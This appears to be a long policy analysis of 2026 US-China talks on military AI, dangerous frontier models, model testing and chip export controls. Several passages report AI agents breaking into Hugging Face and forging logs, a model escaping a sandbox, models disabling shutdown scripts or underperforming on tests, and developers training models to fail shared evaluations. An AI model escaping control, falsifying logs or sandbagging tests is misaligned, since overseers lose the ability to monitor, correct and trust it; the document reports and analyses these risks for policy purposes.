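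American officials other than Bessent have offered some support. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House the same day, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more about the agreement but had no answer by publication. At a UN arms conference in Geneva, American diplomats told other delegations that Trump and Xi had "discussed" the need for human control over autonomous weapons, which falls short of saying they agreed on it, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("The killer robots are already here"), a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

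The presidents very likely discussed this, and Xi had little reason to disagree. In May, Meng Xiangqing, who led the Chinese delegation at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference in Singapore, said humans must keep the final decision over weapons, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. But Trump and Xi may have agreed on little more than that general idea. The word "major", which limits the rule, comes only from Bessent's account.

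### Three test cases

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much a person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that they should work these out before terrible harm occurs.

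Since the purpose is to avoid war, a sensible reading would count an operation as major if the other country could see it as starting or widening a war. A person would count as involved if they knew roughly what the weapon would attack and had a real chance to say no.

A warship under attack may have only seconds to shoot down incoming missiles, so the crew switches its defences to automatic and the system fires at anything that moves like a missile. The crew can turn the system off, but nobody approves each shot. Bessent's broadest wording might forbid this, and neither the US nor the Chinese navy would accept such a ban. His other two versions would allow it, because intercepting a missile is not normally a major action.

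Automatic air defenses can mistake crewed aircraft for missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A similar mistake involving a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan could become a major incident even if nobody had launched a major operation. A sensible rule would let the system fire on its own but require an operator who can stop it, and would restrict automatic mode when crewed aircraft are nearby.

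**A drone swarm launched by one order.** A commander sends 300 drones to destroy aircraft at a foreign air base, and the drones divide the targets among themselves. The attack is clearly major, and it fully meets Bessent's third version because a human launched it. Whether the commander controlled the attack depends on how much the order specified. An order to hit parked military aircraft inside the fence within the next hour leaves the drones few choices. If the order is to find and destroy air defences anywhere in a province over two days, the drones make most of the important decisions.

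Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that an artillery commander doesn't choose where each shell lands. But the Red Cross told the Geneva conference that an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

When software proposes targets, an officer may have only seconds to approve each one. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, Antena 3 reported, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers shared the work and had probably picked many of the targets beforehand. Still, the pace shows why commanders want machines to help, and why they might stop checking the results.

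Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong. Officers with time to look into each proposal might catch 40 of the errors, so ten wrong strikes would go ahead. Officers with a few seconds for each might catch five, so 45 would go ahead. In both cases, a human would have approved every strike carried out. Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in this way.

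Human judgment isn't always the better safeguard. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but frightened sailors reported that it was descending to attack.

| Case | Major? | Does a person take part? | Does a person have real control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Usually not | Yes, by switching it on | Only if an operator can stop it in time |
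| Drone swarm | Yes, against another country's forces | Yes, by giving the order | Only if the order limits targets, area and time |
| Seconds to approve | One strike may not be, a day of 1,000 is | Yes, every time | No, without time or evidence to check |

If "involved" means only that a person took part, the condition is too easy to meet. It would rule out a fully automatic war, but hardly anything armies are now building.

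### What each country's own rules allow

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The original 2012 text, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Even American officers have misread the directive as a ban. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites a colonel who said that a human had to authorise each engagement, and says he was "simply wrong".

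*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense revised that January, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but operator-supervised weapons that automatically defend ships and bases against fast attacks are exempt. An attack swarm that picked its own targets would normally need the review, and the military could use it if it passed.

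These rules are changing. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 text may not reflect current practice. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what Hegseth would do if the new version cut testing or limited human judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

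The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. In the new version, approved in April without an announcement, the Pentagon expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon also wrote that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current systems, so this doesn't contradict the Pentagon's expectations for future ones.

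Other decisions show the same trend. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines for establishing the command, with the aim of starting operations by October 2027.

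China's public position sounds stricter, but it covers less. In a 2022 working paper for the UN arms talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human takes part at any stage of its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it can learn on its own and go beyond what people expected of it.

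On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions, so the category includes almost nothing an army would want to buy. The swarm at the air base would no longer be unacceptable if it had a recall button. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal under the laws of war.

According to the same paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, which includes people being able to suspend them at any time. If Xi used "human control" in that sense in Shenzhen, he may have meant little more than the ability to suspend a weapon. Bessent was talking about a person's role in launching an operation. The two men could sincerely agree and still have different rules in mind. Meng's phrase about the final decision suggests a stricter Chinese standard, but he was answering questions at a conference, and the working paper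 is worded more carefully.

Chinese commanders face the same temptations as American ones. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Meng described the growing role of large AI models in wartime decisions as part of a dangerous trend.

### A Coruña and Geneva

Both countries had chances in 2026 to make written commitments with other governments. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits produce non-binding principles. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, 85 countries attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of them endorsed the final declaration at the time. The list of endorsing countries in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's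 *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, but it includes neither the United States nor China.

Support from the two powers had been shrinking. Both endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second in 2024. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the second text won more than 60 endorsements. Both powers sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Dawn's report suggests that some other governments held back because of tensions between Washington and its European allies, so the low number of endorsements in Spain doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected the principles.

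The two countries' positions differed more at the United Nations. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The Geneva conference opened on 16 November. It brought together the 128 parties to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, who can act only by consensus. Russia led the resistance to a binding treaty, and the United States was also reluctant. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

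On 21 November, delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons settled for two more years of work. A group of government experts will develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

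China risks little by supporting a treaty while Russia is blocking one, and a treaty based on China's definition would restrict it very little. Meng had also said that China wanted a binding agreement "when conditions are mature", which leaves the timing open. The American position seems inconsistent with Bessent's announcement, made the day before the conference ended. But a government can consistently make a general promise to one rival and refuse a treaty whose definitions 127 other countries would help to write.

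### Why nobody can check

Countries can count missile silos by satellite and warheads through inspections, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting, which a technician could change in a few minutes once the inspectors had left.

Foreign inspectors would have to examine the targeting software to check the setting, and they could learn how to deceive or defeat it. Even with full access, they couldn't tell whether an officer had studied a target or pressed the button out of habit. According to Anews, public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack.

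Neither military is open enough to make up for this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through its review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming. Since Pentagon officials won't give American reporters a list of these weapons, they are unlikely to share one with Chinese officers.

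Sealed records could help a little. Each time an officer approved a strike, the computer would save a record and calculate a short code from it. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. Each military would send the other its codes every day, which would reveal nothing about the targets. After an accident, the military responsible could hand over the one record in question, and the other side could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had edited the record since the code was sent. The method would not expose an officer who had entered false information or a strike that was never recorded. It could support an honest explanation after an accident, but it couldn't prove that a country was keeping its promise in general.

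### What an unverifiable promise can do

In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would no longer aim nuclear missiles at each other. Neither country could verify that the other had complied, and either could have re-aimed its missiles within minutes. The pledge was mainly a gesture, but it was easy to make and harmless. An unverified agreement can also be dangerous. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

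Whether such a promise works depends on what each side gains by cheating. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to keep people in charge of an important military decision or automate it. These are illustrative payoffs for the United States, where a higher number is better:

| | China keeps people in charge | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps people in charge** | 3 | 0 |
| **US automates** | 2 | 1 |

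Here the United States would prefer that both countries keep people in charge, but it fears being the slower side. If *p* is the chance that China keeps people in charge, then doing the same is worth 3*p* to the United States on average, and automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Keeping people in charge is therefore better if *p* is more than one half. A promise that raised American confidence from 40 to 60 per cent would change the decision, even though nobody could verify it.

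Now suppose the faster side wins the battle, so automating when China does not is worth 4 to the Americans instead of 2. Automating is then worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* they get from not automating. A Chinese promise not to automate would therefore not change their choice, however much they trusted it.

Nuclear launch decisions probably resemble the version in the table, since a leader gains very little by letting a machine decide on nuclear war and has good reason to fear a mistake. Swarms and fast targeting look more like the version with the higher reward. The 2024 statement is therefore easier to believe than the Shenzhen one, though it is just as hard to check.

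The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection in 1990 that applies even to the easier case. In the table, the United States does better if China keeps people in charge, whether or not the United States does the same. A US government that planned to automate would therefore make the same promise as an honest one, so Beijing would have little reason to believe it, and words alone may not raise *p* at all.

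A public promise also affects people at home. An American or Chinese officer who opposes removing the approval step from a weapon can cite the president's word, and a legislator can ask whether the budget is consistent with it. Training manuals and staffing plans are hard to fake on a large scale, and foreign intelligence services can read some of them. A promise works much better in a published text than in a remark on television. Published texts also work against the United States at the moment, because Chinese officers can read in American doctrine that machines are expected to initiate actions while people watch.

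## Dangerous models: misuse, loss of control and testing before release

Civilian companies build most of the models that the AI dialogue concerns, and for a time only the developer can use each new model. During that time a government can test the model, ask the company to hold it back or limit who gets access. The US and China test for rather different things, and in November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release.

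### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

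Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to fix what they could before attackers had similar tools, which Anthropic expected to happen soon.

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* reports that they called the meeting at short notice and invited only banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase couldn't attend, though his bank was already a Glasswing partner. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that most of the chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings, so it was perhaps less of an emergency than it sounds.

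Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but outsiders could check at least the flaws in OpenBSD, the video software and Linux, because Anthropic had reported them to the programs' maintainers, who had fixed them. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and large organisations often run software with known flaws they have not yet fixed.

By May, Bessent expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI, and his staff were already helping the largest banks (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Banks can now report weaknesses to a federal hub called Gold Eagle, but a cybersecurity lawyer warns that doing so could expose them to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

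A year earlier, senior officials in the administration had mocked AI safety. Mythos posed a danger that they could explain to a bank director, and American companies could not keep such abilities to themselves. Singer expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. By September US officials were worried about a Chinese model at the level of Mythos, Reuters reported, and Chinese companies had unveiled products that they described as similar.

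In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to Reuters' *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. He had some reason for concern. Chinese users of Linux benefit when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in it, but the partners are unlikely to be checking software that only Chinese banks and power companies use. Anthropic had also named China among the states behind past cyberattacks, and called the new abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead.

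### Models that nobody can recall

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, acknowledges the main problem with open-weight models, which is that users may remove or weaken the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the company designs the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Both criticisms are fair, though the second suits China because its leading developers publish their models' weights.

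Beijing may be prepared to act on misuse. In July Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models because of the hacking abilities that Mythos had shown, according to Reuters. Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). If both measures went ahead, both governments would be limiting Americans' access to Chinese models, but criminals would still have the copies they already held.

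Defenders would lose something too. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because the more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the work. Investigators, like attackers, have to ask a model how an attack works.

A delay may therefore make more sense than a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that models like Mythos reveal 10,000 serious flaws in common software and that people fix a fifth of the remaining flaws every month. About 2,600 would be left after six months and about 700 after a year. A company that published an equally capable open-weight model after twelve months instead of six would give attackers roughly a quarter as many flaws to use. In practice the gain would be smaller, because programmers keep adding new flaws and some hospitals hardly ever update their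 computers. But the delay would protect both Chinese and American hospitals, and the developer could still publish the model.

### Agents that escape

The two countries were further apart on loss of control when Chinese experts in the unofficial dialogues expressed doubts about very powerful AI. But TC260 has taken the risk more seriously with each version of its framework. In 2024, it wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025, it added that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence. In 2026, it cited industry reports of models that had disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broken out of a test environment and into real systems.

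People can worry about an AI agent with a network connection without believing that machines will surpass humans in every area. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator called for particular vigilance about models that leave sandboxes and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In the same article, Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

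Escape is probably the easiest danger for the two governments to discuss, because neither wants its own companies' agents running loose.

### A protocol on non-state actors

In May Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. "Proliferation" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means more countries or groups getting the bomb. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium, which is slow to produce and which inspectors can weigh, but anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them in hours.

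A protocol for AI would therefore have to rely on more ordinary measures. Companies could guard their parameters against theft, check who their customers are, watch for abuse and hold back some open-weight releases. The leading American companies already do most of this because they sell access to closed models, but Chinese companies would have to change how they do business, so the same rule would burden China more. Bessent indicated that the rule would be American. He told CNBC that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

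The phrase "non-state actors" also leaves out the US government, which seems to be the attacker Chen had in mind. Reuters reported in September that a blog linked to Chinese state media had called for any limits on frontier AI to apply equally to both countries' models. Washington could meet part of this concern without giving Mythos to Beijing. If Chinese companies delayed their most dangerous open-weight releases, American companies could use the time to warn Chinese software makers about flaws in their products, as they already warn the makers of Linux.

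After the New York talks, Bessent said the next step would be to define shared protocols on AI agents that nobody can control and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. No text had appeared by 6 December.

### Asking companies to police themselves

Before those talks, the Americans had suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information about attacks, much as banks do. A company that catches criminals using its model could close their accounts and pass on the internet addresses and malicious code they used, so that other companies can look for them. Sharing between countries is useful because a gang banned by an American company may well open an account with a Chinese one.

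US and Chinese AI companies would find it hard to share reports of misuse when they suspect a state is behind it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and it believed that the Chinese state sponsored them. If Anthropic had sent the details to Chinese AI companies, the attackers might have learned how it caught them. Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to report an operation that they suspected was American. An exchange of this kind would probably be limited to ordinary criminals, such as gangs that lock up a hospital's files for ransom, but it would still be worth having.

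Chinese companies must also report software flaws to their government, so an American company couldn't assume that its warning would stay private. Even within the United States, companies have legal reasons not to share warnings, as Gold Eagle shows. And this kind of policing doesn't reach open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

Bessent seems to have limited trust in AI companies. After the New York talks, he criticised them for putting the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent while asking Washington for protection from lawsuits. In the July break-in, according to OpenAI and outside researchers, the agents tried to hide their actions by forging logs. A company that polices itself depends on such logs, so even an honest one might have nothing to report until someone else noticed the damage.

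### How each country tests models

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests closed models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it needs no agreement to test Chinese open-weight models because it can download them. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the tests as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether the US would also use the results of a joint testing programme to criticise Chinese models publicly.

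Trump's June order added voluntary cybersecurity reviews of models before release. The Washington Examiner reported that the administration also pressured Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, so companies may not feel entirely free to refuse a review. By September the administration had not published the review criteria, according to Reuters. Singer told Reuters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, which Chinese officials can't judge from unpublished criteria.

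China publishes more of its rules, but the binding ones cover less of this danger. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that a company may have to register its service and pass a security assessment before launch, and that regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. Much of the testing concerns what a model says. Under a technical document that TC260 issued in 2024, a service should give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of sampled test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of those it ought to refuse. The questions cover topics such as socialist values, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking into banks.

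TC260, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, covers hacking and AI escaping human control in its non-binding safety framework. Carnegie treats version 2.0 as a guide to how the country's experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The committee published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, six days before the New York talks. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the cyberspace regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training. The committee also counts other countries' export controls among the risks to AI security, but American officials would not accept those controls as a subject for shared testing.

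China may introduce binding rules on AI agents. In May the regulator and two other bodies told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

China's counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutes. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis traces it to a small group of scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s and gained standing at home by taking part in international meetings. Its members test models, but the association has mainly represented China abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a planned world AI organisation will replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. It is unclear which Chinese body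 would be the right partner for CAISI to compare tests with.

Both systems also have gaps around a model's release. Zhao points out that publishing a model's parameters may not count as offering a service to the public, so Chinese rules may miss open-weight models, which most need checking in advance. The American reviews are tied to release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A Chinese company could have the same kind of accident long before it had a service to register. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies during training, which neither country requires.

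### What they could safely exchange

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four ways joint safety work can backfire. It may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on common protocols and on ways of verifying claims about AI than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

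Scott Singer co-wrote the paper, yet a year later he urged the two governments to start with how to test models for extreme risks. The two positions are compatible if one separates the method of a test from its contents. Singer wanted the countries to discuss how to organise red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not to share specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive material.

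On that basis, the candidates run roughly from safe to dangerous:

| What they might exchange | What it is good for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and incident categories | Both sides mean the same thing by an alert | Each pushes wording that suits its own companies |
| Ways of organising tests | Fewer dangers overlooked | Little, if they leave out the prompts |
| Ways of testing sandboxes and monitors | Fewer escapes | An attacker learns what the monitors miss |
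| Results for unreleased models | Early warning | The other side learns who is ahead, and at what |
| Question sets on hacking or pathogens | Scores that both can compare | The other side trains on them |
| How a company guards its models | Fewer thefts by criminals | A spy learns where to start |

The consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the first meeting would probably aim to define basic terms, such as "frontier model". Even this could be difficult. A definition based on the computing power used in training could miss a dangerous model built by a Chinese company with fewer chips. If the definition depended instead on what a model can do, someone would again have to test it.

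Sandboxes and monitors look more promising. Bucknall and colleagues thought it less risky to evaluate the systems that supervise a model than the model itself. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method for detecting that an agent has left its sandbox could be shared in the same way, if engineers can describe it without describing the model.

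Test results are more sensitive, but they become less useful to a rival over time. Anthropic published only short codes for unfixed flaws, of the kind that could seal military records, and promised the details later. CAISI could publish codes for its test results in the same way and reveal the results after a year. This would give no early warning, but after a few years each side could better judge whether the other's reports were honest.

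The paper's advice on evaluations is somewhat dated. It suggested avoiding sensitive subjects such as hacking and working instead on a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Since Mythos, both governments want to discuss hacking more than anything else. False content is also a sensitive subject, because the Chinese government tests models for socialist values.

### Sharing a hacking test

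Suppose CAISI has a test of 200 tasks. In each, a model has to break into a copy of some software that has a flaw, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Suppose also that Beijing asks for the test so that Chinese companies can run it before they publish open-weight models.

If a company learns that its model solves 120 of the tasks, the company or the regulator may decide to delay the release, which would make American banks safer.

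But the automatic check also makes the test useful for training. A developer can let a model attempt each task thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked, which is how companies already train models to write software. Bucknall and colleagues noted a milder version of this problem: someone who wants a dangerous ability can use a measure of it to track progress. They also worried about elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

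How much this matters depends on what the other side already has. If a Chinese company has 5,000 hacking tasks of its own, another 200 of the same kind add only 4 per cent, too little to justify a diplomatic dispute. Public sets also exist, including CyberGym, which Anthropic used to show what Mythos could do. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and according to Singer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's. The tasks worth protecting are the few that go beyond what the other side already has or can find publicly, especially any that copy the real systems of a power grid or of Fedwire, since those would also show an attacker what the target looks like.

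Sharing test tasks also makes the results unreliable. A company needs a low score to release its model. A developer who knows the 200 tasks can train the model to fail them, so that one able to solve 120 appears to solve only ten. Models sometimes fail tasks they could solve even without such training, as TC260 warns. Testers therefore need tasks that the developer has never seen, which they can't have if the two governments exchange all their tasks.

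One way round the problem is for each government to keep its own tasks secret and run them on the same models. Both can download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They would then exchange only the scores, as in this invented example:

| Open-weight model | American test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% |
| B | 35% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 65% |

The Chinese test is evidently about 15 points easier. If Beijing later said that it held back any model scoring above 60 per cent, Washington would know that this meant about 45 per cent on its own test, even though neither side had seen the other's questions. The comparison is least reliable for models stronger than the best open-weight ones, and these will include the most dangerous models. A government could also misreport an open-weight model's score, but the other side could check a surprising score by running the model on its own test, since anyone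 can download it.

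## Export controls, copied models and the attempt to keep them out of the talks

The United States wants to talk to China about dangerous AI models without discussing the chips that companies need to build them. After the New York talks in September, Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Biden's officials had taken the same position before the Geneva talks.

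As they did at Geneva, Chinese officials see the controls as a reason to distrust American offers of cooperation. In September China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI and trying to monopolise computing power, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. But in the same statement the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, without making an end to the controls a condition for talks.

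### The chips China may buy

Since 2018 Washington has tightened its controls to limit both China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. It loosened one of them this year. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip that is a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, which issues export licences for the Commerce Department, had until then presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application if the exporter can show that:

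- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips;
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will come to no more than half of those to users in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed what the chip can do;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely.

None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer will train. A Chinese company could meet them all, build a model as good at hacking as Mythos and publish its parameters.

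The exception covers only users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the bureau's default is still to refuse. This restriction makes more sense if the aim is to track the chips than if it is to keep them from Chinese companies.

Few Chinese companies have ordered H200 chips. In November Bessent attributed the "paucity" of orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips, Mint reported. That is plausible, since Chinese chipmakers need customers and an American licence may not last. Bessent also had reason to stress the low numbers, because a policy that sends few chips to China is easier to defend in Congress. Another likely cause is that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. If so, orders may pick up now that Washington has restricted renting.

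### Renting chips abroad

As the United States tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the rise to an October 2023 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting computing power to such a company. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore rented time on them in neighbouring countries. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad need a licence to buy chips, according to Tolomia (2026), but renting continued.

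The rule of 16 November is meant to stop this remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

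The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs permission before it rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, and centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Chip sellers must find out who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the company receiving the chips has its headquarters in the United States and the parties report each transaction.

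The bureau maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental. The *Toaster* article, written by lawyers, is openly sarcastic about that claim, since many companies had built data centres on the understanding that such rentals were allowed. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that American rules may prohibit more than companies thought.

### Treasury and Commerce

The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but its press release, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau released the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments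 had helped draft the new limits, sat beside Trump as he called Xi a friend.

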